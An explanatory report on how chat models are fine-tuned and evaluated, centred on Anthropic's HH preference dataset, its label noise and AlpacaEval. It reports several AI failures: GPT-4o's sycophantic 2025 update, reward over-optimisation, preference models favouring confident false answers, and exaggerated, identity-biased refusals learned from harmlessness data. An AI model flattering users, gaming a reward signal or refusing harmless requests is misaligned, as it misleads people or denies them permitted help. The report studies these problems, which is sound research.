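# The Anthropic HH dataset and length-controlled AlpacaEval as measures of chat fine-tuning

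## Background: fine-tuning a chat model and comparing its answers

The AI company Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (the HH dataset, or HH-RLHF) in 2022. It records which of two replies from an AI assistant people chose. AlpacaEval is an automatic test from Stanford University in which one language model, the judge, compares a chat model's answers with the stored answers of a fixed model, the baseline, to produce a win rate. Since 2024 its main figure has been a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Developers train and test chat models on the HH dataset, and use AlpacaEval to see whether training improved a model's answers.

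The Anthropic HH dataset and length-controlled AlpacaEval are used here as measures of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Interpreting their results requires knowing what that training does.

### From a base model to a chat model

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation of the text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model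 from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped. Base models also reproduce whatever else their training text contains, including misinformation and toxic language (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first step. Developers collect prompts with good replies and continue training the model on them, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Only the tokens of the reply count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Special markers around each message show whose turn it is, and training on an end marker teaches the model to stop. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used on the order of 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

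In imitation training, an example reply shows one acceptable answer but not which answers are worse, and somebody has to write it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an expert reply themselves. This is the reason for the second step, preference training, which uses preference pairs. Each pair is one conversation with two alternative final replies, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The HH dataset consists of such pairs.

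In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a preference model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for a whole reply. The chat model then writes replies to a set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

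The score is a stand-in for human judgement, and enough optimisation will produce replies that score well without being good. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced the HH dataset, measured the effect. They split their pairs in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the two models as the training signal. Up to about 150,000 training samples the two preference models broadly agreed about the chat model's progress. After that, the one that supplied the training signal gave higher average scores than the one held back. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. They maximise

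average score − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the chat model from before this stage, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two models' probabilities over replies have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving.

Developers fine-tune chat models in different ways. Bai and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning on example replies and instead used something closer to a built-in prompt. Large developers now add further stages. Lambert describes two that had become common by 2026, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and merging several specialist models into one. He writes that preference training still mainly adjusts style and fits replies to people's subtler preferences.

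### From scores to probabilities, and DPO

A preference model needs a rule that connects its scores to the choices people make. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, A and B, to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a person picks A. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, 88% when it scores 2 points higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

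Training adjusts the preference model until the rule assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for one pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. The rule is an approximation because it gives each reply a single strength and treats all disagreement between people as noise around that strength. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, and Bai and colleagues convert one point of preference score into about 174 Elo points. AlpacaEval's correction for answer length is also a logistic regression.

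Rafailov and colleagues used the rule to get rid of the separate preference model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the penalised objective above. For any given way of scoring replies, mathematicians can write down the chat model that does best on that objective: it takes the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for the score gives

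r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the trained model, π_ref the reference model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference r_A − r_B. What remains is a set of probabilities that the two models can report directly. Developers put that difference into the logistic rule and train on the pairs as they would on any yes-or-no classification task.

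For example, suppose β = 0.1 and training has made the chosen reply about 150 times more likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply about 150 times less likely. The natural logarithm of 150 is close to 5, so the score difference is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, and the implied probability of the human choice is again 73%. (Small changes per token can produce a factor of 150, because the probability of a whole reply is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens.) Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

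In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than reinforcement learning. It became popular among open-model developers in late 2023, after they found that it needed lower learning rates. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still gives better results for those who have the resources for it, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify. A chat model trained with DPO also implies a score for any reply, which is useful for measurement because anyone with access to the model's probabilities can test it on preference pairs.

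### Why evaluation comes down to comparing answers

A request for a travel post about Hawaii has no single correct answer, because many good posts are possible and they may share few sentences. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, so they work badly when a good answer can look nothing like the reference. More references would help only if they covered the range of valid answers, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that such a set is difficult to collect.

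Tests with an answer key tend to miss what chat fine-tuning changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that users strongly preferred fine-tuned models to their base models, while benchmarks like MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, could not effectively distinguish the two. The remaining option is to show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Zheng and colleagues built Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors do this by putting a question to two unnamed models and voting, and gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

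Human comparison is slow and costs money. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate a single model on 805 instructions, and a developer may have dozens of training runs to compare. So developers use a strong language model as a judge, giving it the question, both answers and an instruction to pick the better one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

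That figure is the main argument for using a judge, but one of the paper's own examples is a reason for some caution. The question was how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. The base model, LLaMA-13B, repeated itself. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on it, gave three tidy examples, and GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, calling it accurate. But the first of those examples said that bond purchases push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down. Most readers would probably still choose Vicuna's answer, so GPT-4's verdict was a reasonable guess at human preference even though it missed the factual error.

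When a question has a correct answer, it helps to give that answer to the model judging the responses. In a test on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in only 3.

The tools in this report all appeared within two years. Anthropic's researchers described the HH dataset in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper. In 2023 a Stanford group built AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators, and in May it released AlpacaEval, a simplified version of AlpacaFarm's evaluation. The DPO paper appeared the same month. In the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) date AlpacaEval 2.0 to 3 January 2024 and length-controlled win rates to 12 March 2024. Version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the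 baseline and the judge. Length-controlled win rates were added after leaderboard entries had shown how much a model could gain by writing longer answers.

### Predicting choices, winning comparisons, behaving well

A claim that fine-tuning improved a model can mean at least three things. The model may better predict which reply people choose, its answers may win more often against another model's, or it may behave better with its users. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

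The HH dataset is used to test how well a model predicts which of two replies people prefer. The usual measure is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one. The model only ranks existing replies, most of them from Anthropic's early models, and doesn't have to write any. A preference model can therefore do well even if it can't answer a question. A DPO-trained chat model can answer questions, but it could rank two replies correctly and still write something worse than either.

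AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model. The model has to write its own answers, so the test is closer to what a developer cares about, but a win rate holds only for one judge, one baseline and one set of 805 prompts. Lambert warns that supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests without a matching gain in harder abilities.

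Neither the HH dataset nor *AlpacaEval* establishes how a model behaves in use. The harmlessness part of the HH dataset can test whether a model predicts which of two replies a crowdworker found more harmful, but a correct prediction does not show that the model's own replies are harmless. The *AlpacaEval* documentation advises against using the test to decide whether to release a model, and warns that it does not measure the risks a model could pose.

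A model can do well in comparisons and still behave badly, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and acknowledged that no evaluation before release had tracked sycophancy. Because the favourable trial results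 came from real users, a judge that imitated human preference perfectly would probably have favoured the update too.

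## What the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness dataset contains

Anthropic gathered the HH dataset as two collections, using nearly the same chat interface for both. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one collection does much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal that counts as the better reply in the harmlessness data tends to count as the worse one in the helpfulness data. A score on the HH dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection it came from.

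### From a conversation to preference pairs

A crowdworker typed a message into a chat window and saw two replies, A and B, from one model or from two different ones. The worker picked one on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. The conversation continued from the picked reply, with two new replies after each message the worker wrote. Each choice produced one comparison, and a typical conversation produced about four.

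Anthropic's instructions to workers used the example of someone who has a cat, has just got a dog, and wants the two to get along. A conversation that began this way could yield the four preference pairs below. The first row is based on the good and poor replies in the instructions, and the other three are invented.

| Pair | Conversation before the two replies | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
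| 1 | The worker asks how to introduce the dog to the cat | Do it slowly, and give each animal a place to retreat to | A request to describe the pets in more detail |
| 2 | Pair 1 with its chosen reply, then a question about how long this takes | Often some weeks, depending on how relaxed the cat is | It depends |
| 3 | Everything so far, then a question about what to do if the dog chases the cat | Put the dog on a lead and end the meeting calmly | Let them sort it out |
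| 4 | Everything so far, then a request for a summary in two bullet points | Two bullet points | A long paragraph |

The fourth pair repeats nearly all the text of the first three, and the same person made all four choices, so a thousand pairs contain less independent information than a thousand separate conversations.

Workers on the helpfulness task could ask for help with anything that can be done in text. Anthropic later suggested harder requests, such as rewriting a passage in another style or answering questions about a long document. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful, but told them to reward honesty. They also told workers to distrust web links and statistics, because the model had no internet access and often made these up. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. The instructions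 also said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so a refusal can be the preferred reply even in the helpfulness data.

Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest preference on the scale, and weighted the rest equally. Workers had been told to use the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad. The dataset therefore has no ties and lacks many of the comparisons between replies of similar quality, so a model's preference accuracy is probably higher on it than it would be on all the workers' comparisons.

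Most of the comparisons came from a small group of people. The researchers first hired US-based workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, assuming that good writers would also be better at choosing between replies. They did not screen workers by how often their choices agreed with other people's, and later found that agreement was low. They also hired freelancers through Upwork. The regular group had about 30 people, half from each site, but the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. A larger pool of MTurk workers worked less regularly and did mainly harmlessness tasks, so the helpfulness and harmlessness data came partly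 from different people.

### The reversed choice in the harmlessness data

The harmlessness task was a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the task in detail. Workers had instructions to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, they picked the more harmful reply by their own standard of harm, and the conversation continued from that reply.

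For the harmlessness data, workers picked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic reversed these choices for training so that a preference model would learn to score the less harmful reply higher. In the released harmlessness pairs, "rejected" therefore marks the reply the worker picked, and "chosen" marks the other.

The reversal also affects the text before each pair. In the pets example, the history before the fourth pair contains the chosen replies from the first three. In a harmlessness conversation of the same length, the history would contain the three rejected replies, because the worker continued the conversation from those. Bai and colleagues describe helpfulness conversations as becoming more desirable as they go on, and harmlessness conversations as becoming less desirable.

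Bai and colleagues collected the data this way because two replies per turn give a red-teamer twice as many chances to catch a failure, and following the worse reply lets the attack develop. They had also noticed in early versions of the task that workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke bad behaviour while picking the least harmful reply.

The drawback is that the data contain few good answers to a harmful request once a conversation is under way. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. But a model could probably score very well on red-team prompts just by declining to answer, which is much easier to learn. Some of their earlier chat models did something similar, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts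 partly fixed this. They advise anyone collecting new harmlessness data to have workers pick the better reply instead.

### Parts, counts and file format

Anthropic's models improved during data collection, and the dataset's three parts correspond to the models in use. Nearly all of these models had 52 billion parameters.

The base part uses a context-distilled model, which Anthropic had trained to behave as if every chat began with a long prompt of exemplary conversations. For the rejection-sampled part, the same kind of model wrote several replies, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the base data selected the best ones to show to workers. The online part comes from chat models trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks. During this phase, Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and Anthropic then paired the edited version with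 the original. Edits affected less than 10% of the online data, but people did partly write a few of the chosen replies.

The approximate counts in the table are from Bai and colleagues. The exact counts are from *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a training method that uses the dataset.

| Part | Pairs according to the 2022 paper | Released for training | Released for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
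| Helpful, base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Harmless, base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Helpful, rejection-sampled | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Harmless, rejection-sampled | 2,000 | no separate part | no separate part |
| Helpful, online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The release has four folders of preference pairs: harmless base, helpful base, helpful rejection-sampled and helpful online. The 2,000 rejection-sampled harmlessness pairs have no separate folder, and in its description of the files, Anthropic mentions harmlessness data only from the base models. Helpfulness pairs make up about 74% of the training data.

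Papers give different sizes for the same release. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 161,000 pairs, counting only the training set. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 169,352, counting both training and test pairs, and *Leftover Lunch* (2023) rounds that total to 170,000.

Each line of the data files holds one preference pair as two complete conversations with the speakers marked. The prompt has no separate field, so a developer who needs it on its own, as for DPO, has to cut each conversation at the start of the last assistant turn. The lines do not record how strong the preference was, who made the choice or which conversation the pair came from. Grouping pairs by conversation therefore requires matching their opening text.

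### The red-team transcripts

The same repository contains a separate set of 38,961 red-team transcripts, which Anthropic released in August 2022. Each record is one whole conversation between a worker and a model, with these fields:

| Information | Fields |
|---|---|
| The conversation | The full transcript |
| The attack | The worker's short description of the plan, and a harmlessness score for that description |
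| The outcome | The worker's own rating of the attack's success, from 0 to 4, and the harmlessness score of the assistant's worst reply |
| The model | Its type and number of parameters |
| The worker | An anonymous identifier, and whether the worker came from Upwork or MTurk |
| The topic | Up to six tags, for a random sample of 1,000 transcripts |

The harmlessness scores come from a preference model, with lower scores meaning more harm.

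These records lack the reply that the worker did not pick, so they are not preference pairs. Matching a high-scoring transcript with a low-scoring one would pair two different conversations, not two replies to the same prompt. A preference model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise unpleasant topics without learning anything about good replies.

The transcripts cover more models than the preference pairs do. Ganguli and colleagues had workers attack models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four types, including a plain language model and one trained with reinforcement learning. Nearly half of the transcripts, 17,739, come from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. The researchers collected so many because they used the workers' choices in those conversations to train the harmlessness preference model. The transcripts therefore probably overlap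 a good deal with the harmlessness pairs, which would make them unsuitable as unseen test data for a model trained on those pairs.

The transcripts are useful for studying how attacks succeed and for building classifiers that detect harmful text. They cover the attacks people might try unevenly, because about 50 of the roughly 300 workers made about 80% of the attempts, and some workers repeatedly used a template to ask for insulting terms for different groups. According to the accompanying datasheet, the collection does not cover all possible harms, and nobody should use it to train models to be more harmful.

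### Training a model to imitate the chosen replies

A "chosen" reply is only better than the rejected one, and both can be poor. Fang and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how to make an omelet. In the chosen reply, the assistant asks whether the user wants it to look like a typical omelet. In the rejected one, the assistant says that making omelets involves physical and social activity. Most people would probably make the same choice, but neither reply explains how to make an omelet.

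This does little damage when a preference model is trained to compare replies, but it is a problem in supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, especially those in the harmlessness data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the dataset, found that many of the chosen replies there were themselves harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse. Bai and colleagues had already called the harmlessness data "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

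Developers often fine-tune on the chosen replies anyway, as a first step before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their DPO work, and *RLTHF* and the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues both followed their procedure. This step gives DPO a reference model that already writes in roughly the style of the data. It is a poor way to produce a good assistant, because even the best helpfulness replies come almost entirely from 2022 models, and training on them would make a recent chat model write worse.

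Developers who train a model to imitate the "chosen" texts should check which tokens count towards the loss. If only the final reply counts, the model imitates the better of two replies. If every assistant turn counts, then in the harmlessness data the model also imitates the earlier replies, which workers had picked because they were harmful. As a further safeguard, Fang and colleagues scored each chosen reply with a separate preference model and left those with negative scores out of the imitation loss, while still using them for comparisons.

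### Which subset to use

Many papers that report training or testing on "HH" make it hard to tell which data they used. *BPO* (2024) drew 30,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness data and used no harmlessness pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) removed samples longer than 512 tokens, which left 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness pairs for training. The release contains 118,263 helpfulness pairs, so those 34,873 probably came from the base part alone. *DEFT* (2026) started from another team's filtered copy and also used a version with an added ChatGPT answer for each prompt. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gave each of five simulated participants 120 pairs, with the text cut to 300 characters.

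Each of these choices can suit a particular experiment, but their results aren't comparable. Even the length filter could affect results, because long samples tend to come from later in a conversation, and Bai and colleagues found that preference models are somewhat more accurate on the first exchange than on later ones.

The choice of subset can change which model looks better. *SuperHF* (2023) used a preference model to score replies from several models to HH prompts, including LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca-7B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions.

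| Model | Average score, helpful base | Average score, harmless base |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.07 | −3.79 |
| LLaMA-7B | −1.73 | −3.49 |

Fine-tuning appears to have improved results a lot on the helpfulness prompts and worsened them slightly on the harmlessness prompts. The combined score also depends on the mix of prompts. Alpaca's two averages would combine to about −0.95 on a test set with the same proportions as the released training data, and to −1.86 on one with equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. If a paper reported only one of these figures as "HH", readers couldn't tell whether a better score came from a better model or an easier set of prompts.

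The helpful base part is a reasonable place to start for checking that a preference-training set-up works, because it is large, does not have the reversed labels, and has pairs that are relatively easy to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final preference model was 74% accurate on the base test data, 70% on the rejection-sampled data and 67% on the online data. They attribute the decline to the improving quality of the replies, which makes the better one harder to identify. The online part is therefore the hardest test of whether a model can distinguish between fairly good replies, though it has only 1,137 test pairs.

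Only the harmless base part directly tests whether a model prefers the less harmful reply. It is a poor measure of how well a model handles harmful requests, because few of its replies handle them well. Training a general preference model requires both collections, because a model trained on one does badly on the other. Helpfulness pairs are more numerous, so Bai and colleagues tried giving the harmlessness pairs extra weight in the loss. A weight of two or three raised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness accuracies. Larger models were less sensitive to the balance between the two kinds of pairs.

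A test result such as "71% on HH" could refer to any of the subsets above, so it is best to report a separate accuracy for each part, along with the number of pairs and any filtering. For example, another developer can try to reproduce "71% on the 2,354 helpful base test pairs, with no length filter".

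## How reliable the dataset's labels are

If crowdworkers sometimes chose the worse reply, a model that always identified the better one would still disagree with some labels. A preference accuracy of 71% could be close to the best possible score or well below it, depending on how many labels are wrong.

In one small check, Bai and colleagues compared Anthropic researchers' choices on about 320 test pairs with the crowdworkers' choices. The two groups agreed on about 63% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference models were several percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on the full test set.

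### The highest score the labels allow

Suppose that every pair has one better reply, and that a researcher and a crowdworker each identify it with the same probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². Setting the sum equal to the observed agreement gives

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63

q = ½ × (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)) ≈ 0.755

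On these assumptions, about a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a perfect predictor would match only about 75% of them. The sample is only 320 pairs, so random error alone could put the true agreement anywhere between about 58% and 68%, and the perfect predictor's score between 70% and 80%. If those pairs were unusually hard, a perfect predictor would score higher on the full test set.

The assumption that the researchers and crowdworkers were equally skilled is doubtful, because the researchers knew what the data were for and may have judged more carefully. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers must have been right only 66% of the time to produce the same agreement, which would make 66% the ceiling.

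Pairs also differ in difficulty, which can only lower the estimated ceiling. In the extreme case, everyone labels the same 26% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 74%. Agreement is still 63% (26 plus half of 74), but even a perfect predictor scores only 63%. Less extreme mixtures of easy and hard pairs give a ceiling between 63% and 75%.

The researchers' and crowdworkers' errors are probably not independent either. If both groups are misled by the same fluent but false answers, they agree more often than they would with independent errors, and fewer than 75% of the labels are right. A predictor that always picks the better reply would then score below 75%, but a preference model can exceed that limit by learning the crowdworkers' mistakes.

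Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's preference models did learn such habits. The researchers tested them on a separate set of comparisons, partly written by hand, about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The worse reply is long and confident, and gives the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538. The preference models strongly favoured the worse reply. The best model made three confident mistakes on this test, all of the same kind. Still, it was right on 86% of the comparisons, above the average human score of 75% that Bai and colleagues cite, so it had learned a good deal from the labels.

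The largest preference model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. This would be expected if many of their mistakes were random, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of training pairs. In a test set, however, each wrong label lowers a good predictor's score.

Anthropic's final preference model scored 74% on the base test data, which is therefore close to what a perfect judge might achieve. Its 67% on the online data is harder to interpret because nobody has published how often people agree about those pairs, though they probably agree less often than on the base data.

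### Later estimates of the noise

Other researchers have estimated the share of wrong labels without asking people to judge the pairs again. Two of their estimates are also about 25%, but neither strongly confirms that figure.

*RLTHF* trained a preference model on all the human labels and found that the model scored the rejected reply higher in 25% of the HH pairs. This is the model's error rate on its own training data, so it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. Each disagreement could be due to a mistake in the label or in the model.

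The second comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025), which introduces Hölder-DPO, a variant of DPO. Its loss gives almost no influence to pairs whose labels are very unlikely under the model. After training, a formula estimates the share of such pairs in the data. The estimate for the HH dataset was about 25%, the highest of three datasets.

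The researchers tested this method on film-review data by swapping the labels of some pairs. Its estimates were accurate up to a true error rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of labels swapped, the default setting gave an estimate of 24%. The true error rate of the HH dataset could therefore be much higher than the estimated 25%. The method's estimates were nearly perfect on a version of the HH dataset with improved chosen replies, but the better reply is much easier to recognise there.

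Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspicious labels, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH items, or 39%. The released training data contain 160,800 pairs, so each item is a single reply, and the tool seems to have treated each reply as simply good or bad. If so, a poor reply marked "chosen" would look like an error even if the alternative was worse and the crowdworker chose correctly. In three datasets that rate replies individually, Cleanlab flagged only 1% to 6% of the items. The 39% probably reflects how often "chosen" replies aren't good more than how often people chose wrongly.

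The phrase "wrong label" covers several problems. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes having annotators re-judge samples of human feedback, and sorts the doubtful cases into six sources of unreliability. One was plain mistakes, the only cases where a correct label could be restored. In other cases, the question was a matter of taste, such as which book to recommend, or both replies were greetings. Annotators also disagreed about how much minor spelling errors matter, and in some pairs both replies were toxic.

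### What the "chosen" harmless replies are like

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the harmlessness data to see whether the chosen replies were any good. They first read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled by hand a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations. They checked only how the assistant had dealt with the request, and didn't dispute the crowdworkers' ideas of what was harmful.

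| Category | What the chosen reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer: produces nonsense, repeats the question, misunderstands it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

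Random sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. The labelling is a larger source of uncertainty. The researchers did it themselves and labelled each conversation only once, so there is no way to tell how often two of them would have agreed. But even if they misjudged many replies, acceptable ones would still be a minority.

In the dataset's defence, its labels only compare the two replies in a pair. Anthropic never asked crowdworkers whether the reply they had not picked was harmless, as Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge. The 43.7% is therefore not an error rate, since a label can be correct even when both replies are harmful. It is legitimate for a preference model to learn which of two harmful replies is less bad.

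The defence holds for the labels' accuracy, but not for their usefulness in teaching a chat model what to do. When both replies are harmful, the label shows only which is worse, and the model gets no example of a good answer. When the chosen reply fails to answer, the model may learn to do the same. Pairs of bad replies are also hard to rank consistently. When the Hölder-DPO researchers read the HH pairs that their method had flagged, they found many in which both replies supplied information that a model ought to refuse to give.

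The requests vary widely in seriousness. Chehbouni and colleagues automatically grouped them into ten topics, including theft, violence, drugs and privacy, and labelled one group "irrelevant". One crowdworker asked whether time flows only forwards, and another asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data don't record how severe a request is, so a model gets as much credit for correctly ranking replies about soup as for correctly ranking replies about a violent crime.

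### Exaggerated refusal

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained models on the dataset to test for exaggerated refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. They had reason to expect it to affect some groups of people more than others. When they searched the prompts for 50 identity terms, "old", "young" and "American" were over-represented in the helpfulness data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data. A model could learn to treat the mention of some groups as a sign that a request is harmful.

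They used three older models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They fine-tuned each on the chosen replies and then applied DPO, using one of three versions of the data, which were the helpfulness pairs alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without any pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe. The models trained only on helpfulness pairs refused almost no prompts, and at most 1.4% of the unsafe ones. The results for the other models were as follows.

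| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more, and they refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones. But some of these refusals are not what a developer would want. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches a model apologising for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. They think the models learned this from the many chosen replies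 that fail to answer.

To compare groups, the researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, making 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Models trained on the filtered data refused fewer safe prompts for almost every term. This is fairly good evidence that models trained on the full dataset had learned to associate the terms with harm, although filtering also removed the rest of each conversation and left less data to train on.

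Filtering mostly made the models refuse less often, without making them better at distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe ones. With GPT-2 large, the gap between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts was 27 percentage points before filtering and 26 after. The gap grew by about one point for OPT and shrank by six for Pythia. The researchers say they did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset.

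The models were deliberately small and old, so these percentages don't predict what would happen with a recent chat model, which can already tell many safe requests from unsafe ones. But anyone who trains on the harmlessness data can easily repeat the test by sending the new model harmless prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

### The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues had seen a version of this problem in the early chat models that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. They thought this happened because refusing is easier to learn than helping. During reinforcement learning, their chat model's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

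Part of the conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both explain how to commit a crime and refuse to. But the conflict also depends on the model's size. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight of the harmlessness pairs in the preference model's loss by ten, accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell by 7.4% for their smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for their largest (52 billion). They suggest this is because larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

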